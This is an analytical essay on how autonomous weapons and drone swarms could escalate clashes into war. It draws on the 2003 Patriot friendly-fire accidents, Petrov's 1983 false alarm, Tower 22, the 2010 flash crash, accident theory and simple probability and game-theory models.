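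B's planners needn't be reckless either. They might choose 1.3 because they believe A answers at 0.7. That would make the multiplier 0.91, so they would expect a clash to shrink to about a quarter of its opening size in five minutes. Both governments would expect the fighting to die down, but it would grow tenfold.

Even good intelligence leaves A with a wide forecast, because every exchange compounds the remaining error. If A's analysts correctly place B's rate between 1.2 and 1.4, their forecast for the end of the five minutes still ranges from three to 32 times the opening attack.

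Automated systems that react to each other can escalate without anyone intending it, as two booksellers' pricing software did in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that Amazon was listing two new copies of an out-of-print book about flies for more than a million dollars each, and he described the case in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post archived by the AI Incident Database. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software then set its price at 1.270589 times that. The first rule looks harmless, since it only undercuts a competitor by a fraction of a per cent. But the two factors multiply to about 1.268, so the prices rose by more than a quarter every day. At that rate, a book priced at 100 dollars would pass 23 million dollars in a little over seven weeks. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93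 before somebody noticed and the cheaper one dropped to $106.23.

Nobody bought the book, so nobody lost money. Prices changed once a day, and Eisen could work out both rules from public listings in about a week. A commander in a five-minute clash would not have that chance. Automated trading has done serious damage within minutes, most famously in the 2010 "flash crash" of American share prices.

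The model leaves out many factors, some of which, such as limited ammunition, would make a real clash less dangerous. Suppose A opens with 10 drones, B's rate is 1.3 and each side has 200 drones. B runs out during the ninth exchange, less than three minutes in, and the growth stops. By then the two sides have launched a combined total of nearly 400 drones. With unlimited stocks, they would have launched about 1,400 over the full five minutes.

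If both forces had to pause after every fifth exchange, officers would first look at the clash when it was about 2.2 times its opening size, instead of ten times. Either side could also end the sequence alone by ordering its force not to reply, since in this model B attacks only in response to A. That side would have to absorb the last attack unanswered and trust that no other was coming.

Real forces also don't respond at a fixed rate. They lose launchers, miss, and ignore small provocations, and their governments may change the rules. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders try to look tough during negotiations by tightening their defence policies and programming them directly into their drones. One border violation then sets off a chain of automated responses that ends in a world war that kills almost everyone. The scenario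 is a few lines of fiction and gives little support for that ending, but it does identify a plausible way for b to rise from 1.1 to 1.3 without the other side learning of it.

### Why nobody can test the pair

A's engineers could find out whether a clash would fade by running both forces against each other in a simulator, but they would need B's software. Scharre expects rivals won't share their algorithms. If B shared its software to prove that the clash would fade, A could practise against it and learn to beat it, as the attackers did with KataGo.

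Altmann and Sauer describe a related problem with verifying a ban. They argue that no state would let outsiders inspect the software that runs its weapons, and that any state that did could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left. A joint test would have the same problem, because its results would hold only until either side next updated its software, and neither could be sure when the other had done so.

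B might keep its software secret and announce how its force will respond. A would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that wants to deter an attack has a reason to exaggerate its response, and one that wants to calm a crisis has a reason to play it down. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba carry weapons that fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. A Soviet leader who believed this might have turned back, but the Americans would have had to convince him that the weapons were real, and he might have thought they were bluffing.

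Each side must therefore test its force against its own guess about the enemy. Captured equipment and intelligence reports can inform that guess, but weapons are already hard to test in peacetime, and an unknown opponent makes it harder. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that modern AI systems are harder to test than conventional weapons because they are brittle, meaning that their performance can fall sharply when conditions change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that even well-tested individual systems could produce catastrophic outcomes when armed forces deploy them together. In the model, even very precise tests of A's rate of 0.9 would give A no information about b.

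If the software has learned its behaviour, A can estimate its own rate only from trials, so it may not be sure even of the 0.9. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists to verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. That paper is mainly about language models that advise or stand in for leaders, rather than the software inside a drone.

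A could try to learn b by provoking B slightly, for example by sending two drones to the border and counting how many come out to meet them. This is risky, and the answer may be wrong. If B's software ignores any group smaller than 20 drones, A will see no reaction and conclude that B is hard to provoke. The probe would also show B something about how A behaves.

Altmann and Sauer go too far when they conclude that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms would clearly be unpredictable. Eisen could forecast the booksellers' prices to about five significant digits once he knew both pricing rules, and an observer with access to both sides' software might be able to predict how a simple enough pair of weapons would interact. The people fighting can't predict the outcome because they know only their own side's rules and have no time to work out the other's. With large swarms running learned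 software, even the observer might fail.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents seems to fit this situation. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, the links between parts are so quick and direct that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

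His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve on their water line closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Any of these faults would have been easy to fix by itself, but nobody had thought about what they would do together.

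Rare failures also become likely with enough repetition. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. A large campaign can involve millions of encounters, and each million would produce about a hundred such attacks.

The 1 in 10,000 figure may be wrong. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from engineers and the lower ones from managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

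Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, started from the common finding that most organisations doing dangerous, tightly coupled work under time pressure will at some point "fail spectacularly". They then examined an apparent exception, the crews who launch and land jets on American aircraft carriers. Of all the activities their group studied, they considered this the closest to the "edge of the envelope", with the most extreme conditions and the least stable surroundings. Later researchers credit the success of such high-reliability organisations to thorough training, constant awareness that things may go wrong, and routinely learning from near misses.

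The US Navy's submarines provide the best evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost one submarine, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

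This record shows that people can make a dangerous and complicated machine much safer. It doesn't refute Perrow, who expected accidents eventually and set no date. That is a weakness of his theory, since no run of safe years, however long, could count against it. The opposing research also has gaps. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, and those parts may not have been typical of the whole. A carrier's flight deck is one such part, but the ship also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed some six thousand people.

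Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still cause harm and so be unsafe. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Nancy Leveson said in the trade magazine Control. She thinks safety emerges from how components interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the lessons of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

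Leveson's account fits the clash between A and B better than either of the older theories. A's drones respond at a rate of 0.9 and B's at 1.3, and all of them work as designed. Excellent crews on both sides would make the two rates more dependable but would not change their product. High-reliability methods also depend on people reporting near misses to colleagues who can act on them, and A's crews have no such colleagues on B's side. Scharre doubts that all armed forces could match the submarine service even within their own ranks, noting that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

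If safety depends on how the systems interact, somebody has to control those interactions. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once when prices fall too fast, but war, as Scharre puts it, has "no arbiter to call 'time out'". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* also notes that the exchange stops the trading, not the individual traders, and that a battlefield has no equivalent authority.

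### When the danger does not compound

Much of the added danger depends on both sides having fast automated forces that respond to attacks by attacking. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism they describe does not take effect if only one side has such forces. Officers on the slower side then decide each response, so the exchange can go no faster than their decisions. The automated side's weapons can still malfunction and cause damage, but one attack doesn't automatically trigger another in the same way.

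A system that only shoots down incoming weapons also adds little to the danger. According to the Lowy Institute, Russia and Ukraine are both rapidly deploying drones and interceptors that use autonomous AI, so machines already fight machines there. But an interceptor that destroys a drone gives the enemy's software nothing new to respond to, unless the enemy has programmed it to treat the loss of a drone as an attack. Existing automatic defences are also easier to control, according to PAX, because their operators are usually next to them and can see what is happening and switch them off, and because they look for simple targets such as shells and missiles in the sky. The line between defence and attack is not always clear, however, because some of these systems can also shoot back at the source of incoming fire, as Altmann and Sauer mention.

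Human approval on even one side slows the escalation. If an officer in A takes ten minutes to authorise each reply, 15 exchanges last more than two and a half hours instead of five minutes, which gives the two governments time to talk. Scharre compares the human to a circuit breaker because human approval separates each engagement from the next. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is less hopeful because it expects commanders under time pressure to defer to the machine's recommendation, so their involvement might only delay the escalation. Both views can be right, since an officer who approves every recommendation slows the escalation but leaves the multiplier at 1.17, while one who sometimes refuses lowers it.

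A side can also protect itself by choosing a lower rate. If A is confident that b is no higher than 1.5, it can answer at 0.6 to keep the multiplier at or below 0.9. But B then knows, or may learn, that A will always hit back more weakly than B struck, and A's government may worry that this invites attack.

Distance also reduces the danger, since the two swarms in Altmann and Sauer's example react so fast only because they are close together. Armed forces already at war have less room to expand a clash than forces that have not yet fired. The riskiest deployment is therefore an armed patrol near a rival during a crisis, and reusable drones make such patrols practical. No one sends a Harpy on patrol, because launching it already amounts to a decision to attack. A fully autonomous drone can go out and come back, and Scharre warns that a commander who sends one out before any fighting begins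 may be letting its software decide whether to start it.

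## What have fast automated systems already done wrong?

The best-documented failures of fast automated systems come from air defence, nuclear early warning and the stock market. None was a battle between two fully autonomous forces, and in most of them someone had a chance to overrule the machine. They are still useful because investigators worked out in some detail what the machines did and what people managed to do in the time they had.

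### A British jet over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. John Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the same approach unsuitable for a weapon used at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and radar contacts are easier to misread.

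At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's stored description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The description was very broad because it covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had.

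The system also sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The airmen did not know, as the cockpit did not display a warning for some failures of that kind. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the traffic overhead. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed.

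American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits when the contact is a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and perhaps its life.

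Scharre counts three safeguards that failed together: the computer's identification, the friend-or-foe check and the human who had to approve the shot. A dead transponder contributed to all three failures. The Tornado sent no reply to the friend-or-foe check, which was one of the reasons the computer classified it as a missile, and the operator then accepted that classification.

### A missile that did not exist

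Commanders responded by ordering the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready", which was meant to give people time to check again.

According to Hawley, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile on 2 April. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know they were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

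US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version. It said in a summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their reports seemed to confirm one another and made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas in the other account nobody meant to fire yet.

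The two versions may overlap. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. If he is right, the agreement between the batteries added very little evidence. Three reports are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent, and these came from similar equipment in the same electronic clutter.

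An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because he doubted the crew knew they had fired at anything other than a ballistic missile. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

The US Air Force made a more effective correction by taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. By then, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, the first remedy, the standby order, had contributed to the next accident. Adding a human step makes an automated weapon safer only if the person taking that step knows what the machine will do next.

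Scharre points out that human control limited the damage, because people could halt the Patriots after each mistake. A fully autonomous version might have had many chances to repeat the first mistake. Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. Of the 2003 incidents, this one most resembles a clash between two forces that misread each other, although both were on the same side and one had a human pilot.

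### Two wrong shots in eleven

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft. Mistakes therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements, a rate that Hawley (2007) calls unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots mistakenly engaged about 0.005 per cent of them.

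Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A better system that shot down all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 41,000 for a missile would still have been wrong in one of its ten shots. To be wrong in only one shot in a hundred against the same nine missiles, it would have had to mistake no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

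There were more chances to make a mistake than there were sorties, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported 60 batteries and millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of the 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives a figure of only 54 batteries, which hardly changes the result.

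Now suppose that the chance of a wrong shot is one in a million at each look. The chance of at least one wrong shot in n looks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which grows as follows:

| Looks at friendly aircraft | Chance of at least one wrong shot |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 10 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |
| 2,460,000 | 91 per cent |

If this weapon fired wrongly once in every million looks, a trial with 10,000 looks would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. A month of war would have produced between two and three wrong shots on average, and would probably have killed somebody. That average is close to what happened, but the error rate is an assumption, and many sorties never came near a Patriot.

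The formula also wrongly treats each look as independent of the others. The Tornado's faulty transponder, for example, would have given no reply to any battery the aircraft passed. For the same average error rate, failures that cluster in this way make both an accident-free war and a war with many accidents more likely.

### Why the crews believed the screen

After the invasion, Michael Vane, the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team blamed automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation. People with this bias stop checking the machine closely and tend to accept its recommendations.

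The army had encouraged this. A board of inquiry described a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and criticised training that relied on rote drills. Earlier trials had shown that the Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

The army had received a warning in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that early in the air campaign, computers directed the Patriots' responses and soldiers had no part in decisions to fire. Stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars produced false targets. Engineers changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars, and the units switched to manual firing. But the army concluded that the Patriot worked.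 According to MIT Technology Review, President George H. W. Bush said it had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles, while a congressional panel later concluded that it had downed no more than four of 47. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode. More than a decade later, an officer who had worked on the investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

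Patriot crews in 2003 had reason to trust their screens. Nine of the eleven targets they engaged were real missiles, and doubting a real missile could be fatal. But the screens gave them little help in recognizing the two that weren't missiles, and they had about a minute to find help elsewhere.

That suggests looking for causes that predate the crew's actions. *Patriot Wars* and the earlier review both trace the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made over many years. *Machine Failing* (2024) emphasises procurement. It argues that armed forces often leave software development to contractors and limit what the eventual users can contribute, and that theories about normal accidents and high-reliability organisations neglect this. The overly broad description of an anti-radiation missile seems a good example, because somebody wrote it long before the Tornado took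 off and the crew in Kuwait could do little about it in the minute they had.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic system the army already had. The invasion instead involved a few slow missiles and an enormous number of friendly aircraft. An army that sets up its weapon for one of these situations will be badly prepared for the other, and it may not know in advance which it will face. Crews now learn to question the system's identifications, though in 2017 Hawley still thought their training was too short.

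### The officer who doubted the computer

People can resist automation bias, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning system called Oko reported an American missile launch. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down an airliner flying from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation, according to Scharre's book *Army of None*.

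The warning system eventually showed five intercontinental missiles. Its duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report any attack to his superiors. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he suspected the new computer system was wrong, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

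Petrov had some idea of what a first strike is for, and the computer's report did not fit it, though he had no better sensor than the computer did. An engineer could write the same judgment into software as a rule to disregard attacks by five missiles or fewer. But an enemy who found out about the rule would know that he could launch up to five missiles and have the software disregard them.

Scharre uses the Petrov case to argue for keeping a person in the decision. The case shows that human judgement can catch an error no designer foresaw, but not how often, since a different officer might have followed orders. Headquarters might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can say that Petrov alone prevented a war. People remember him because his doubt was justified, and they would use the case to argue for automation if he had dismissed a real attack.

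### Four minutes at Tower 22

American soldiers overlooked a real attack on 28 January 2024. A drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, officials said the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

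The army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, came to a different conclusion. Shortly after 4 a.m. the base received a warning that militias were discussing a drone attack. At 5.30 the night crew watched an American drone finish its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, but the crew and its surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed. The attack drone struck at 5.35.

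The crew either had not assessed the object or had not recognised it as a drone, and they had not identified it as friendly. Operators told investigators about two objects they had taken for birds or considered too distant to matter. Nobody ordered the base to take cover. The crew worked twelve-hour shifts and were unsure who could make decisions, and their radars could not tell whether an object was a drone. Higher command had refused the base a better radar and a weapon that could shoot drones down. The attackers may also have timed the strike to coincide with the landing.

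Of these cases, Tower 22 is the best argument for more automation, but mainly for automatic warnings. An alarm for any unidentified object heading towards the base would have given people several minutes to reach the bunkers. A false alarm would only have disturbed their sleep, though too many alarms about birds would soon have led them to ignore the warnings. An automatic gun would have had the harder task of destroying one drone and sparing another in the same piece of sky, which is much like what the Patriots got wrong in 2003.

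### Newer accidents

Friendly fire has continued, but several of the best-known recent cases provide little evidence about autonomy. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the ship fired two missiles in about a minute, and that by the time commanders saw what was happening it was too late to stop it. Both airmen survived. Investigators called the accident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication. Speed made the mistake harder to correct, but the investigators did not single out automated target selection as its cause. Their findings seem closer to the Defense Science Board's complaint, almost twenty years earlier, that American air defences did not share information.

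On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, so this was probably a pilot's action rather than another Patriot accident.

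On 4 December an American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz. Abraham reports in *Iran war* that preliminary findings suggest another American aircraft was responsible, and that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The military has not yet published the circumstances, so it is too early to say whether automation played a part.

Accidents with one-way drones are harder to reconstruct. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 exploded, presumably destroying much of the evidence of what its software had done. The Patriot investigators could question the operators and, in the Tornado's case, read the aircraft's data recorder. Air-defence accidents have also killed civilians. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the operators' role in three airliner shootdowns: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and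 Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

### Programs against programs

The stock market provides the best evidence of what happens when competing automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The official report, which Scharre summarises, traced the start of this "flash crash" to one automated sale. The program's user had not set it to take price or time into account, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes rather than the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which trade faster than any person can follow, then interacted with it and drove prices down.

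Other researchers disputed this explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader based in London with manipulating the market. A senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance between buy and sell orders that helped to cause the crash. If so, the crash was partly a case of behavioural exploitation. Independent studies suggest that several causes combined, and the analyses agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse. Five years after the crash, experts still disagreed about what had started it, even though it took only minutes and the market keeps detailed records. Two armies trying to work out who started a clash between their drones would have less evidence and less reason to believe each other.

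Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. These limit the damage but don't remove the cause. Small flash crashes continued, and Scharre wrote in 2016 that a handful of breakers tripped on an average day. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

A trading halt may cost a trader money, but it does not leave him defenceless, because his rivals have to stop too. Two armies have no regulator to stop them both, so a force that stops shooting first may be destroyed before it learns whether the other side has stopped.

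The coalition in Iraq had something like a regulator, since one air operations centre directed both the aircraft and the air defences. The air force could order the Patriot batteries not to fire without permission, to protect the jets. Enemy ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down.

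## How could a clash between machines widen into a war?

When an American Patriot crew killed two British airmen in 2003, Britain had no reason to think the killing was deliberate. The same mistake between rivals in a crisis would be much more dangerous, because the victims' government would have to work out whether the shot was deliberate and whether to respond.

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. One drone wrongly classifies a sudden turn as an attack and fires. The others fire too, and within two minutes they have destroyed one another and sunk a patrol boat with 30 sailors aboard. No person has ordered any of this, and the fighting stops because no drones are left in the strait. The clash becomes a war only if one government bombs a base on the mainland in reply and the other hits back. People make those decisions, unless they have already authorised longer-range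 weapons to fire without further approval.

Scharre calls escalation at a speed nobody can control a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. In Foreign Policy (2018), he wrote that one would be "downright disastrous". The comparison is limited because drones can fight only what is within their reach, while trading programs could move prices across a whole market.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways a conflict can escalate against its leaders' wishes. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for example because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing it is crossing a line the enemy cares about. The clash in the strait begins as accidental escalation and could become inadvertent if the retaliation hit something more sensitive than the planners realised.

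Invented odds can illustrate how much depends on the political setting. After the first shot, the clash must grow beyond a few drones, a government must read it as deliberate, that government must strike outside the strait, and the other must strike back. If each step has a one-in-five chance in a calm year, the chance of all four is 1 in 625. If a crisis raises each chance to one in two, the overall chance rises to 1 in 16, about 39 times as high. If automation then made the local clash certain to grow, while the other three steps still depended on people, the overall chance would double to 1 in 8.

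### A malfunction or an order?

A government that loses a patrol boat to an autonomous weapon will want to know whether somebody ordered the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes two hypothetical cases with opposite results. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia blames its targeting software, a claim nobody can check. The United States does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, so it can accept the explanation and press for a diplomatic settlement. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. In the second, an American drone fires on a Chinese air-defence system that it has classified as hostile. Both machines are lost along with their records, each side accuses the other, and a war follows.

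The explanation itself carries little information, because a government that had ordered the attack could offer it too. Suppose the victims think there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. An innocent government would certainly plead malfunction, and a guilty one would do so eight times in ten. After hearing the plea, the victims should put the chance of a deliberate attack at:

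(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The plea has barely changed their minds. Grounding every drone of that type would be more persuasive, since a government planning further attacks would rarely disarm itself. If a guilty government would do this one time in ten and an innocent one always would, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. But an innocent government may also refuse, for fear that the enemy will attack while its drones are grounded.

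A claim that a clash was an accident is harder to check when the blame falls on software rather than on a pilot, who can at least stand trial. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has, and that it is difficult to signal that a software accident really was an accident.

Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have raised tensions between states many times. That record comes from forces in which people usually decided how to respond after each incident, so it is better evidence of how governments react to a single mistake than of how they would react to a hundred mistakes in two minutes. The victims' government may also have reasons to retaliate that are unrelated to the cause of the incident. Leys notes that it might want to show that nobody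 can attack it without consequences.

### Restraint that nobody chose

Rivals in a crisis judge each other partly by their restraint. A pilot who flies close and then turns away, or a captain who holds his fire under provocation, shows that he would rather avoid a fight. A drone that turns away may be low on fuel or following a rule that an engineer wrote two years earlier, but the opponent will look for a message in its behaviour whether or not anyone meant to send one. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes autonomous weapons as an element beyond a government's immediate control that still affects the opponent's psychology.

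Altmann and Sauer are more concerned that armed forces will give up the safeguard of human hesitation to gain speed. They mention the false alarm that Petrov doubted in 1983 and another from the Cold War, caused by training tapes fed into a warning system by accident. Both times, people checked again and held back. They had time to do so because a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours.

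The officers in those cases were judging warnings of a nuclear attack, and nobody proposes leaving that judgement to a drone in a strait. A swarm removes the hesitation of the pilot or captain on the spot. That matters because a captain who waits can prevent the incident altogether, though a president can still wait before responding to one.

Advocates of autonomous weapons argue, according to Altmann and Sauer, that a machine could wait longer than a person before returning fire because it has no instinct to preserve itself. A government might well accept the loss of 20 cheap drones to find out whether an attack is real. It would be less willing to wait if the drones were protecting an aircraft carrier.

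Drones also make a show of force less convincing. Sterbenz and Trager, in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, say that autonomous weapons greatly reduce the casualties, expense and political damage that come with using force. A government that sends 20 drones into disputed waters shows much less commitment than one that risks the lives of 200 sailors, so its rival may push back harder than it would against a crewed ship.

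On the other hand, a lost drone leaves no grieving family to demand revenge. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone escorting a fighter rams a Chinese drone over the South China Sea. The two governments accuse each other and send more patrols, but Leys thinks they would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". The lower danger depends on the drones hitting only each other, since the families of the 30 sailors on the patrol boat could demand revenge.

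### The reward for striking first

A government might also start a war deliberately because it fears that waiting is worse. Suppose it values peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 60, and a war in which its rival strikes first at 20. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth:

100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 100 − 80p

This falls below 60 when p is greater than 0.5, so the government will wait unless it thinks an attack more likely than not.

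Now suppose swarms make the opening blow more decisive, so that striking first is worth 80 and being struck first is worth nothing. If peace is worth 100 and p is the chance that the other side attacks, waiting is worth 100 − 100p, which falls below 80 when p is greater than 0.2. Each government will now attack on much weaker suspicion, even though neither has become more hostile. Each also knows this about the other, which gives it more reason to be suspicious.

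Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms change the values in this way. Swarms risk no soldiers, cost little, and are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these qualities would be radically new by itself, and that governments do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. But they think the combination rewards whoever attacks first.

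There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Very small drones carry at most a few hundred grams of payload, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, and another aircraft has to bring them close to the target. Destroying the drones in the strait would not disarm the country that sent them. The values shift from 60 and 20 towards 80 and 0 only if the swarm can reach something vital to the other side, such as its airfields or its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter with the words "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen" in its title.

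NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports in *Risky Business* that Horowitz nevertheless thinks conventional weapons could pose a "large risk" to stability in a crisis, because fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A nuclear-armed government that expects to lose within hours might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, allow field commanders to launch, or plan to fire first. People would still make these decisions, but earlier and with less information.

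Horowitz's 2026 article argues that a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence, because countries that plan for nuclear war already assume that a conventional war has gone badly and that time is short. A fast war might also leave less time for mishaps. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional wars that can become nuclear by accident. In this model, a country's armaments affect the risk partly by changing how long the war lasts. If autonomous weapons shorten a war but increase the number of dangerous encounters per hour, the total risk could rise or fall.

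### Swarms and nuclear forces

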